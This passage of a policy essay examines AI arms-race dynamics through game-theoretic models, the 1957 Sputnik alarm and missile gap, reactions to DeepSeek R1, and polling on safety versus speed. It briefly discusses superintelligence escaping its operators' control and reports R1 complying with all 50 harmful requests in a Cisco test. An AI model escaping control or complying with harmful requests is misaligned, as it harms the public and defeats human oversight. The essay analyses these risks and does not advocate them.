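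In the model, a team scores 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. Its score when a rival succeeds depends on how hostile the teams are. At full enmity, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model draws each team's skill at random from a range, and a wider range makes cutting corners less useful.

Armstrong and colleagues then asked what happens as the teams learn more. For two teams at full enmity, with skill ranging from 0 to 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. When each team knows both skills, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions. Halving the enmity lowers the 33% and 42% risks to about 19% and 23%.

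If this is right, an accurate report of what a model can do could make a race more dangerous simply by showing two rivals how close they are, even if nobody changes their mind about the value of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues thought this conclusion depended too much on one assumption. In the earlier model, the team with the higher score always wins. In theirs, two states compete and luck matters as well. Writing k₁ and k₂ for the two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

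e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

They call m the race's *decisiveness*. A state whose score is ahead by 0.5 wins about 62% of the time when m is 1 and more than 99% of the time when m is 10.

The risk of disaster generally rises with decisiveness, because states are more tempted to cut corners when a small lead decides the outcome. Decisiveness also affects whether openness helps. States that know each other's abilities may find that they are close and cut corners, or that they are far apart and feel less pressure to do so. In one set of simulations with high enmity, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge when m was above about 6, and safer below that. Not knowing one's own ability was never more dangerous than knowing it, but governments are unlikely to choose ignorance.

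A report about AI can affect officials' views of how decisive the race is. They may infer from "Nobody understands why this model is so capable" that progress is partly luck, and from "Anyone with enough chips could build this" that a determined government could buy its way to victory.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same pattern in the Manhattan Project. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and the United States increased spending on the project, which reached 0.4% of national output in 1944. The example fits, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have made it more willing to spend anyway.

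Emery-Xu and colleagues are less convincing when they attribute the American missile build-up to a mistaken belief that the United States was behind. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000, so most of its build-up came after it learned this. The boast may have started a build-up that the armed services and manufacturers then had their own reasons to continue.

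Researchers who study AI directly also disagree about openness. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks the danger is speed, because competitors are already cutting corners. Judging by the models, Kreps's approach is better when one side is well ahead or when a small lead does not decide the race. It could make things worse in a close race between enemies where a small lead is decisive.

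### Whether the danger grows with the prize

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. For the sake of argument, they accept two of the assumptions behind a race: that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

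On those assumptions, it would be rational for a losing state to attack the leader's data centres. The leader could try to hide its project, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could conceal so much hardware and electricity use. If spies can steal the work, the rival keeps up and the leader gains little, but if they can't, the rival may decide to attack.

Losing control of the system would also be worse, because a system that could defeat any army could defeat its owner's. The system would be harder to control, since a sudden leap in ability leaves little time to develop safeguards, and a decisive advantage requires such a leap. Otherwise other states would keep up. Even if the system obeyed its operators, it would give a handful of people enough power to end democracy in the country that built it.

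In the worked example, this means that V cannot become very large while D stays at 100. When V and L are 30 and q is 0.2, both states race. If the warning that raised the stakes also doubled D to 200, qD would be 40 and neither state would race.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a lone defector gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. This threshold is low largely because the example's payoff for mutual cooperation is so much higher than the others.

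Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the US government thinks that a superintelligence it builds has a 10% chance of escaping control, but that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States does not. If the government regards a Chinese superintelligence as no better than a disaster, it will build its own. To prevent this, someone has to convince the government that the 20% figure is too high, which is why Katzke and Futerman strongly emphasize verifying that other states are keeping to an agreement.

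I find their argument strongest against someone who accepts every premise.

Governments can also believe only the part of a warning that suits them. Donald Trump called fears of superintelligence a hoax in September 2026, but he has also proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). A president who holds both views sees a large prize and little danger, so a larger D gives him no reason to stop. The threat to democracy may also fail to deter leaders who expect to be in charge.

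Other researchers doubt that the prize is so large. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even very capable AI would not let a state safely disarm a nuclear power. The defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons, and the attacker could never properly test its plan. If Fearon is right, being left behind is less terrible than it sounds. In the stag hunt above, lowering L from 40 to below 30 removes the reason to race in reply. Reassuring governments about what happens to the loser could therefore encourage restraint as much as frightening them about a disaster. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so the reassurance must be persuasive as well as correct.

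Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about the effects of alarm in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both think that losing control would be costly enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. At lower perceived costs, the result can be a stag hunt, a race, or an outcome in which the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe and the laggard races to overtake it.

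The paper then cites open letters and opinion polls as evidence that people increasingly fear losing control, and concludes that a moratorium is becoming more plausible. This follows only if the perceived advantage of winning stays about the same. The paper's model treats that advantage as a separate variable, but a single report can raise both the fear and the perceived advantage. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

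### What governments ask for after a warning

In April 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. People can direct these abilities at chosen targets, so the reports are a good case for studying whether officials infer power from a report of danger. But the reports only describe the model, so finding out how foreign officials read them would require looking at what each government asked for afterwards.

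A government that asked for help protecting its banks and power stations would be responding mainly to the danger. A national programme to catch up would be a response to the fear of being left behind, and would be evidence that warnings speed up competition. Requests for access to the model are harder to interpret. A finance ministry might want to use it to repair its banks' software before criminals attack, while an intelligence agency might want to use it to break into someone else's software. The two requests could look identical, and the finance ministry could pass the model on to the intelligence agency.

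Public requests are also a biased sample, because a government that wants protection has to ask for it, while one that has decided to build its own version has strong reason to keep quiet.

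## Sputnik in 1957 and DeepSeek in 2025: how a rival's success becomes an emergency

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, and amateur radio operators across the United States could hear it beeping. The launch gave rise to the term *Sputnik moment*, meaning a rival's success that people take as proof that they are falling behind and use to justify a national effort. American politicians and investors used the phrase in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model called R1.

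The third link in the claim about AI requires an audience to accept that there is an emergency. Sputnik and DeepSeek's R1 are the two cases people cite most often, but they turned out very differently. Within a year of Sputnik, Congress had passed two major laws and the government had set up two new agencies. After R1, politicians used much the same language, but several of the policies people now associate with it predated the panic.

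### Eisenhower tries to calm the public

Sputnik 1 weighed 184 pounds and carried little more than batteries and a radio transmitter, so the satellite could not hurt anyone. The rocket was more worrying because it was a version of the R-7, a long-range missile the Soviet Union had first flown successfully that August. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could probably carry a nuclear warhead to Chicago. Even Soviet editors were slow to see how much the launch would impress foreigners. Pravda gave it a short notice on 5 October and most of the front page the next day, after news of the reaction abroad arrived.

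President Dwight Eisenhower was less surprised than most Americans. The United States and the Soviet Union had both announced plans to launch satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a programme of scientific cooperation, and in 1955 he had given America's own long-range missile the highest priority. On 8 October Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, told him that the Russians might have done the United States a good turn by establishing that satellites could fly over other countries, because the Americans wanted to send spy satellites over the Soviet Union. The next day Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota".

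Other prominent Americans contradicted him. Senator Henry Jackson proposed a national week of shame and danger. The physicist Edward Teller said on television that the country had lost a battle more important than Pearl Harbor. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate Democratic leader, opened hearings in November. One of his aides, George Reedy, had advised him that the issue, handled well, would "blast the Republicans out of the water" and make him president. Their case grew stronger in November, when the Soviet Union put a dog into orbit, and in December, when the rocket for the first American attempt to launch a satellite rose about four feet and exploded in front of television cameras.

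Buzan and his co-authors thought that a speaker's authority helps a securitizing move. Eisenhower had been the Allied commander in Europe during the Second World War, and no politician in the country could match his authority on military matters, yet he argued against treating Sputnik as an emergency and lost. Part of his trouble was that he could not show people his evidence, whereas anyone with a radio could hear the satellite. American U-2 planes had been secretly photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, and their pictures, which hardly anyone had seen, had already shown that an earlier alarm about Soviet bombers was exaggerated.

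### The missile gap

In the spring of 1957, months before Sputnik, Eisenhower's government asked a committee under H. Rowan Gaither, chairman of the Ford Foundation, whether the country should build fallout shelters. The committee went far beyond that question in its report of 7 November, warning that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers before they could take off. It recommended that the United States plan for 600 long-range missiles instead of 80 and spend about $44 billion more over five years, when the defence budget was around $40 billion a year.

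Eisenhower rejected most of this advice and kept the Gaither Report secret, but someone leaked it. On 20 December the Washington Post reported that it showed the United States in the gravest danger in its history.

Politicians and journalists began to speak of a *missile gap*, meaning a coming Soviet lead in long-range missiles. The estimates below come from the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop and from secret National Intelligence Estimates that the CIA released decades later.

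| Date | Who made the estimate | Soviet long-range missiles |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | US intelligence agencies | Up to 10 by mid-1959, and 500 two or three years after the first ones |
| August 1958 | Alsop | 500 in 1960 and 1,000 in 1961 |
| June 1961 | US intelligence agencies | 50 to 100 launchers already in place |
| September 1961 | US intelligence agencies | 10 to 25 launchers already in place |

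The true figure in 1961 was four. The early estimates were calculations of what Soviet factories could produce if the government made these missiles its first priority, which it did not. The R-7 took many hours to prepare for launch and needed an enormous launch pad, so Khrushchev deployed only a handful and waited for a better missile.

U-2 photographs could not settle whether the missile gap existed, because the planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union and the missiles might have been elsewhere. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. The next year, American spy satellites, flying over the Soviet Union as Quarles had hoped, showed that the United States had more missiles.

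The alarm was partly justified. Soviet rockets could lift heavier loads than American ones for several more years, and in April 1961 one of them carried the first person into space. The mistake was to assume that a country with better rockets must also have many more missiles.

### What the alarm of 1957 produced

By 1958 Eisenhower had partly yielded. He argued that a lasting gap in space technology would threaten American leadership and national security, as Huw Roberts recalls in *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. In February the government created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) inside the Defense Department, partly to stop the army, navy and air force from running competing space projects. In July Eisenhower signed the law that set up NASA.

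The best-known part of the US space programme went to NASA, a civilian agency required by law to share its findings widely and to work with other countries. This fits poorly with the expectation that security bodies take over after an emergency, although the armed forces and intelligence agencies kept the missiles and spy satellites, which would have mattered more in a war.

The National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower signed in September, is a clearer example of how emergency language can help pass a law. Supporters of federal school funding had failed for years, largely because southern members of Congress feared it would come with orders to desegregate. After Sputnik, the supporters presented education as defence. Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled the bill, later took credit for putting "defense" in its title and admitted he thought the title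 was awful. The law provided roughly a billion dollars over four years for student loans, fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Its opening section says that "the present emergency" demands more educational opportunities.

This is a strong example of securitization, even though none of it required secrecy or the suspension of any law. Congress agreed to spend the money for the sake of national survival after refusing to spend it for the sake of education.

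The government also hurried its missile programmes, bringing forward the Polaris submarine missile and approving the Minuteman. In December 1957 it offered medium-range missiles to its European allies, who were wondering whether America could still protect them. Some of these missiles, called Jupiters, went to Turkey, next to the Soviet Union. Khrushchev complained bitterly about them, and they were one of his reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962. Kennedy secretly promised to remove the Jupiters as part of the settlement. Historians disagree about how much Turkey mattered to Khrushchev compared with defending Cuba or making up for his shortage of long-range missiles. But the rapid American buildup had made that shortage more serious, so either way part of his motive goes back to the alarm of 1957.

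Cooperation in space also followed, though slowly. The United Nations set up a committee on the peaceful uses of space in 1958, and in 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share data from weather satellites. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, and in 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked. But when Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the moon in September 1963, the Soviet government did not take up the offer, and Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing with any communist country without congressional consent.

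### A cheap model and a fall in share prices

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing before it answers, and anyone can download it. DeepSeek said that training V3, the model R1 is built on, cost only about $5.6 million. Roberts points out that the full cost, including hardware, staff and experiments, was much higher.

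Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media promoted the idea that DeepSeek challenged American dominance, according to the analysis firm Graphika (Business Recorder, *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout*). They wanted the release to look like a defeat for America, and Khrushchev had boasted about his missiles for similar reasons. In both cases, Americans who raised the alarm were helping to spread their rival's account.

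On Sunday 26 January, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and Trump ally, posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). On Monday, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington.

Politicians treated the fall in share prices as a sign of how serious the threat was, but investors were worried about demand for Nvidia's chips. They had expected AI companies to need ever more of them, and R1 suggested that good models might need fewer. They feared that AI would become cheap, which would be bad for Nvidia but good for nearly everyone who uses AI. They were wrong about Nvidia, which in July became the first company worth $4 trillion.

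Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, used the phrase in Congress on the day of the crash. In the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he says only that the announcement "has been called" AI's Sputnik moment. A day later he went further, warning in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts* that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere", including militarily. He named the rival and what was in danger, and proposed legislation and investment as the way out.

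Republicans responded similarly. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called R1 a wake-up call and said "we've got to step up our game". Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, called China's progress a serious threat to the economy and to security "in every way", according to *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump’s AI Agenda* (2025), a review of the reaction by the law firm Mintz.

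Some members of Congress were skeptical of DeepSeek's claims. According to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025), the Democratic senator Mark Warner asked whether DeepSeek was really as powerful as it claimed, and the Republican senator John Cornyn passed on a suggestion that China might be lying. Cornyn added that if the technology was real, it was good news, because American companies could build on it. They could download DeepSeek's model, but in 1957 they had no such access to Sputnik's technology.

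Trump also called R1 a wake-up call and told American industry to be "laser-focused on competing to win". But when a reporter asked whether DeepSeek was a national security threat, he said no. He called it a very good development because AI would now cost less (quoted in Internet Governance Project, 2025). By the Copenhagen definition, he refused to securitize the model.

Eisenhower had also refused, and his opponents eventually forced him to act. The president faced less pressure in 2025 because he had acted on most of what the alarmed politicians wanted before they asked.

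### What had already happened

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on safe AI within hours of returning to office on 20 January (Fox Business, *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*). Republicans had promised this in their platform the previous summer. On 21 January Trump announced Stargate, a privately funded plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure. On 23 January he signed an order that made American dominance in AI official policy and gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. Andreessen posted his Sputnik comparison three days later.

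David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, cited DeepSeek's R1 model as proof that revoking Biden's executive order on AI had been right. He said that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Meyer (2025) replied in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies. Even if Sacks had been right about China, R1 could only have justified the decision after the fact, because Trump had revoked the order a week before the panic.

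Mintz suggested on 30 January that DeepSeek might push the administration to finish the Action Plan early, but the White House published it on 23 July, one day after the deadline.

Talk of an AI race with China began years before DeepSeek released R1. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it back to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and shows technology companies using it to argue against regulation and for military contracts. In his farewell address, five days before R1 appeared, Joe Biden warned that AI could create new threats and said that America, not China, must lead the world in developing it, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records. On 21 January, Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war".

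The simplest explanation for Trump's order of 23 January is that he had already decided to race. The order mentions neither DeepSeek nor China, and Meyer thought that DeepSeek had caught the administration unawares. The administration may still have been reacting to DeepSeek before the public noticed it, which would support the Sputnik comparison. V3 had come out in late December, and R1 was already available when Trump signed the order. The Internet Governance Project writes that R1 did not surprise people who followed the field.

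That makes the case less useful for measuring the effect of alarm, because panic can't add much speed to a government already trying to go as fast as it can. In 1957 Eisenhower was trying to hold down spending, so his critics had a policy to change.

### What followed, and what it had to do with DeepSeek

Some measures were clearly reactions to R1. Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices on 31 January, and other states and several federal bodies did the same. Australia issued a security direction on DeepSeek's products, apps and web services on 4 February, and the Czech cyber security agency later published a warning about some of them. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites both documents. Governments usually imposed such bans because DeepSeek stores its users' data in China, so the bans did more to protect government information than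 to speed up research.

On 29 January, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to separate American AI from Chinese AI. His office presented it as a response to DeepSeek in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025). The bill would ban imports of AI technology developed or produced in China, according to Han in *Reacting to DeepSeek, US Senate bill would separate US and China efforts*. It had not become law by the end of 2025. In June, members of both parties proposed keeping Chinese AI out of federal agencies. AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* quotes John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China: "we are in a new Cold War". That December, Congress used the annual defence law to tell the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems.

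Moolenaar's committee had published its own report on DeepSeek in April. According to Liu and Widder's *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026), the report accused Nvidia of designing chips "while skirting US export controls" and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says the report also argued that DeepSeek suppresses or changes politically sensitive answers without telling users.

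The same week, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with earlier American rules. Members of Congress had cited DeepSeek when they asked for this restriction. But officials had been considering the restriction since the Biden administration, so R1 probably made it more likely or brought it forward rather than causing it outright.

The Trump administration then reversed its policy on chips. In May it withdrew the diffusion rule, a Biden measure that would have limited exports of advanced chips to most of the world. In July it let Nvidia resume selling the H20 to China, and in December Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200. Schumer accused him of helping China in the race, in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision To Allow Sales*.

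The people who loosened the rules also said they wanted to beat China. In MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*, Sacks argues for building the largest AI ecosystem, with as many countries as possible using American technology. He and Schumer both treated AI as a race but recommended opposite policies on chips.

Sacks used DeepSeek's R1 to argue against safety rules, Moolenaar used it to argue for tighter export controls, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, used it to blame Biden, who had introduced the export controls. Because people with opposite aims could all cite R1, its release probably did not decide which of them won. Talk of a race may still have ruled out some options, since none of these politicians responded to R1 by proposing talks with China.

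### Whether it was a Sputnik moment

Roberts thought it was not. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia H800 chips bought before the United States restricted them in October 2023, so R1 did not show that the restrictions had failed. Its founder said getting chips was the company's biggest problem. Western companies already knew many of its techniques, and they could copy the rest and use them with more hardware.

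For Roberts, a real Sputnik moment would require China to overtake the United States. This might happen gradually, if Chinese companies became better at using AI in factories, cities and offices, and Americans realised they had spent their money on the wrong thing. Or it might happen suddenly, if Chinese scientists succeeded with a different approach, such as AI that imitates the brain, while American companies kept building larger versions of the same models.

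Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also rejected the comparison in CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. The Soviet Union had built Sputnik largely without American help, whereas DeepSeek relied on American chips and research. AI also advances through a long series of improvements, so no single release can settle the contest. But Atalan still made a case for a larger national effort, warning that the next Chinese breakthrough could be a Sputnik moment unless Washington invested more in AI infrastructure, encouraged open models and reformed its export controls.

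Even a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded, qualified the phrase. On 31 January, Alex Rampell (2025) wrote in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* that R1 was "not exactly Sputnik", since Americans could use it. He also thought the comparison probably understated the event, because AI will affect far more than weapons. He wanted open models and light regulation, which would suit a firm that invests in technology start-ups.

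The best-supported part of the alarm was Schumer's statement that China was catching up. In Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, Sacks said that R1 was comparable to o1, which OpenAI had released about four months earlier, and put the American lead at three to six months. Chinese companies have stayed fairly close since then. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites a comparison that placed Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, though Anthropic and OpenAI both had newer models by then. Schumer also predicted that America would fall behind in everything if it fell behind in AI, but he gave no evidence for this.

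People have also begun to remember R1 as more like Sputnik than it was. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) called it an even bigger deal than R1 and said R1 had used "local chips", although R1's chips were American. A Chinese model on Chinese chips would have been much better evidence that export controls had failed.

### Talk that creates its own evidence

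Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder make a more radical criticism than Roberts or Atalan. They argue that describing the race, whether accurately or not, helps to create it. As evidence, they compare how four groups discussed DeepSeek in the months after R1's release: the US government, the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, users of the American forum Reddit, and users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site.

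They organised the material around three themes, each connecting a political story with a physical thing: sovereignty with chips, scale with data centres, and openness with downloadable model weights. The table gives their summary of how each group saw the Nvidia chips behind R1.

| | Official view | Public view |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A chokepoint that leaks | Nvidia's stock price (Reddit) |
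| China | A blockade that failed (Xinhuanet) | Still bound to CUDA (Zhihu) |

Engineers on Zhihu were proud of DeepSeek but knew that it still depended on CUDA, the software that the American company Nvidia provides for programming its chips. Xinhuanet's triumphant articles played down this dependence. On Reddit, people talked about their investments. Officials in both countries told a story of national struggle that many technically informed members of the public did not share. But these descriptions cover only the dominant view in each group, and Zhihu and Reddit users are a poor sample of the two countries' populations.

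Liu and Widder's main claim is that talk of a race reinforces itself. Officials use it to authorise spending, restrictions and new institutions, which other people then cite as proof that there is a race. For example, export controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for China, a Chinese company did well with it, and American officials cited the result as a reason for more controls.

The dates only partly support this. The United States restricted the H800 more than a year before R1, so officials did not need DeepSeek's success to tighten the rules. The later decisions to allow sales of the H20 and H200 to China also show that the cycle can stop.

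Data centres are a better example. Before R1, the argument for building them was that the best models needed enormous computing power. R1 seemed to need much less, and according to Liu and Widder, American officials responded that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build. Drawing the same conclusion from opposite facts looks suspicious, but Atalan gives an innocent explanation. When something becomes cheaper to use, people often use so much more of it that total demand rises. Comparing texts cannot show whether officials believed this or just wanted the data centres anyway.

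The missile gap fits the theory better than DeepSeek does. The United States built missiles partly to close a gap that did not exist. The Soviet Union, which was now far behind, built more of its own, and by about 1970 it had more long-range missiles than the United States. The American response to predictions like Alsop's helped bring about the Soviet lead he had predicted, about a decade later than he expected. Soviet leaders also had other motives, including their humiliation over Cuba.

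### A signal of parity

American officials learned from R1 how close China was, but very little about whether AI was dangerous. R1 was a *parity signal*, a race signal that a rival has caught up or nearly caught up. The news was about competition from the beginning, so Schumer and Thune did not have to infer from a danger that there was a race.

DeepSeek is therefore good evidence of how race framing works once people have adopted it, and of who benefits, but it cannot show that a warning about danger turns into a reason to race. Showing that would require a case that began with a warning about AI itself, which officials then cited as their reason to hurry.

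Evidence that a rival has nearly caught up can still make AI more dangerous, because the leader may respond by cutting corners on safety, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. David Sacks reasoned similarly when he cited DeepSeek's R1 as an argument against Biden's AI safety rules.

Sputnik was closer to a danger signal than DeepSeek was, since the rocket that launched it could also have killed a great many Americans. But Americans feared a deliberate attack, which they might deter by building more missiles of their own. Building another AI system can't deter an accident or a system that has escaped its owner's control.

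R1 also prompted one warning about AI itself. On 31 January 2025, researchers at Cisco, an American networking company, reported that R1 had complied with all 50 harmful requests they tried. DeepSeek could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. The finding seems to have attracted far less attention in Washington than R1's $5.6 million training cost, and it did not lead to a race or a pause.

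## What changes when AI is handled as national security

Most Americans want the United States to lead the world in AI, and most also want safety rules that would slow it down, so politicians can cite polls in favor of either racing or regulation. Treating AI as an emergency requires the agreement of legislators, officials and company executives as well as voters. According to the fourth link in the claim about AI, security bodies take over once these groups agree.

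### What voters will accept

Zhang and Dafoe, in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), tested whether messages about an arms race change people's minds. They told everyone in their sample that analysts believed the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some people then read a short news article. One version quoted a National Security Council official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk warning that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. A third, quoting Stephen Hawking, gave the same warning and added an appeal to use AI for the good of all people.

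The researchers then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. They also asked whether it should cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. People weakly agreed with both. The official's call to stay ahead changed little, but Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. Hawking's warning described the same danger but had no clear effect, so the drop might be due to Musk's name or to chance. The full survey, *Artificial intelligence: American attitudes and trends*, covered 2,000 American adults, or about 500 per version if the groups were equal.

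More recent experiments concern weapons. In *AI on the Battlefield*, researchers told some of the 2,500 American respondents that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. This raised support for developing American ones. News about allies had this effect too, so fear can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people find a weapon more acceptable once other countries have it. The news did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a Gallup poll. Americans opposed developing AI weapons by 48% to 39%, but their opinions changed when they imagined that another country was developing them.

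People who fear AI may want both more regulation and more military AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries including China and the United States, people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. But in *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, those who saw more risk in AI also tended to be more supportive of its military use. These are only correlations, but they are what one would expect if people who hear that AI is dangerous conclude that it is powerful.

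Several pollsters have asked Americans to choose between caution and speed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that grew out of the National Security Commission on AI. Balara (2025) describes a Fox News poll of registered voters. *The AI Safety Majority* comes from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group.

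| Poll | Choice | Caution | Speed or no rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep rules on safety and data security, or develop AI as fast as possible | 80% | 9% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |

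The result is more believable because sponsors with different interests got similar answers. The polling firm Change Research asked a tougher question that included a possible downside of stricter rules. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that in April 2026 a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China.

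But people give up nothing by choosing safety in a survey, and they may like rules on data security for reasons unrelated to any race between states. Their answers also depend on how the question is worded. When America's New Majority Project, a political polling group, asked people to consider the threat from China, support for the fastest AI development rose by 14 points, but only to 33%.

Survey questions about AI leadership produce more hawkish answers when they mention no trade-off. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 respondents rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a 0-to-10 scale. RAND concluded that the public agrees with the White House that winning the race should be a top priority. The survey doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because RAND did not ask respondents what they would give up to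 win.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found weaker enthusiasm for US leadership in AI in June 2026. Of 3,488 adults, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. While 36% thought China was ahead, only 12% thought the United States was. Americans are not demanding that AI be treated as an emergency, so believing that the country is behind is not enough to create one.

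### What officials and executives accept

Politicians in both parties kept describing AI as a race after the panic over DeepSeek. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that at a Senate hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". That spring, OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and complained about state AI laws. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models, and both companies would have saved money if the government had agreed.

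Warnings about losing to China do not always succeed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that America would lose to China without the ban. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Many senators were defending their states' laws on matters such as child safety. They may still have accepted the idea of a race with China, but they refused to give up existing protections to win it.

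Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 people who work on national security or related subjects, 87% of whom had served in the US government or still did. Their greatest worry was misuse by adversaries, which 72% put among the top three threats. Yet they leaned towards caution when asked to balance speed against safety. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. Among those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they personally found acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level.

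These respondents may be unusually worried. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, and people who agree to answer more than 70 questions about AI are probably not typical of people at the Pentagon. Even so, the survey suggests that not everyone who treats AI as a security problem wants to go faster. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also found little confidence that institutions were ready to provide the safeguards respondents wanted.

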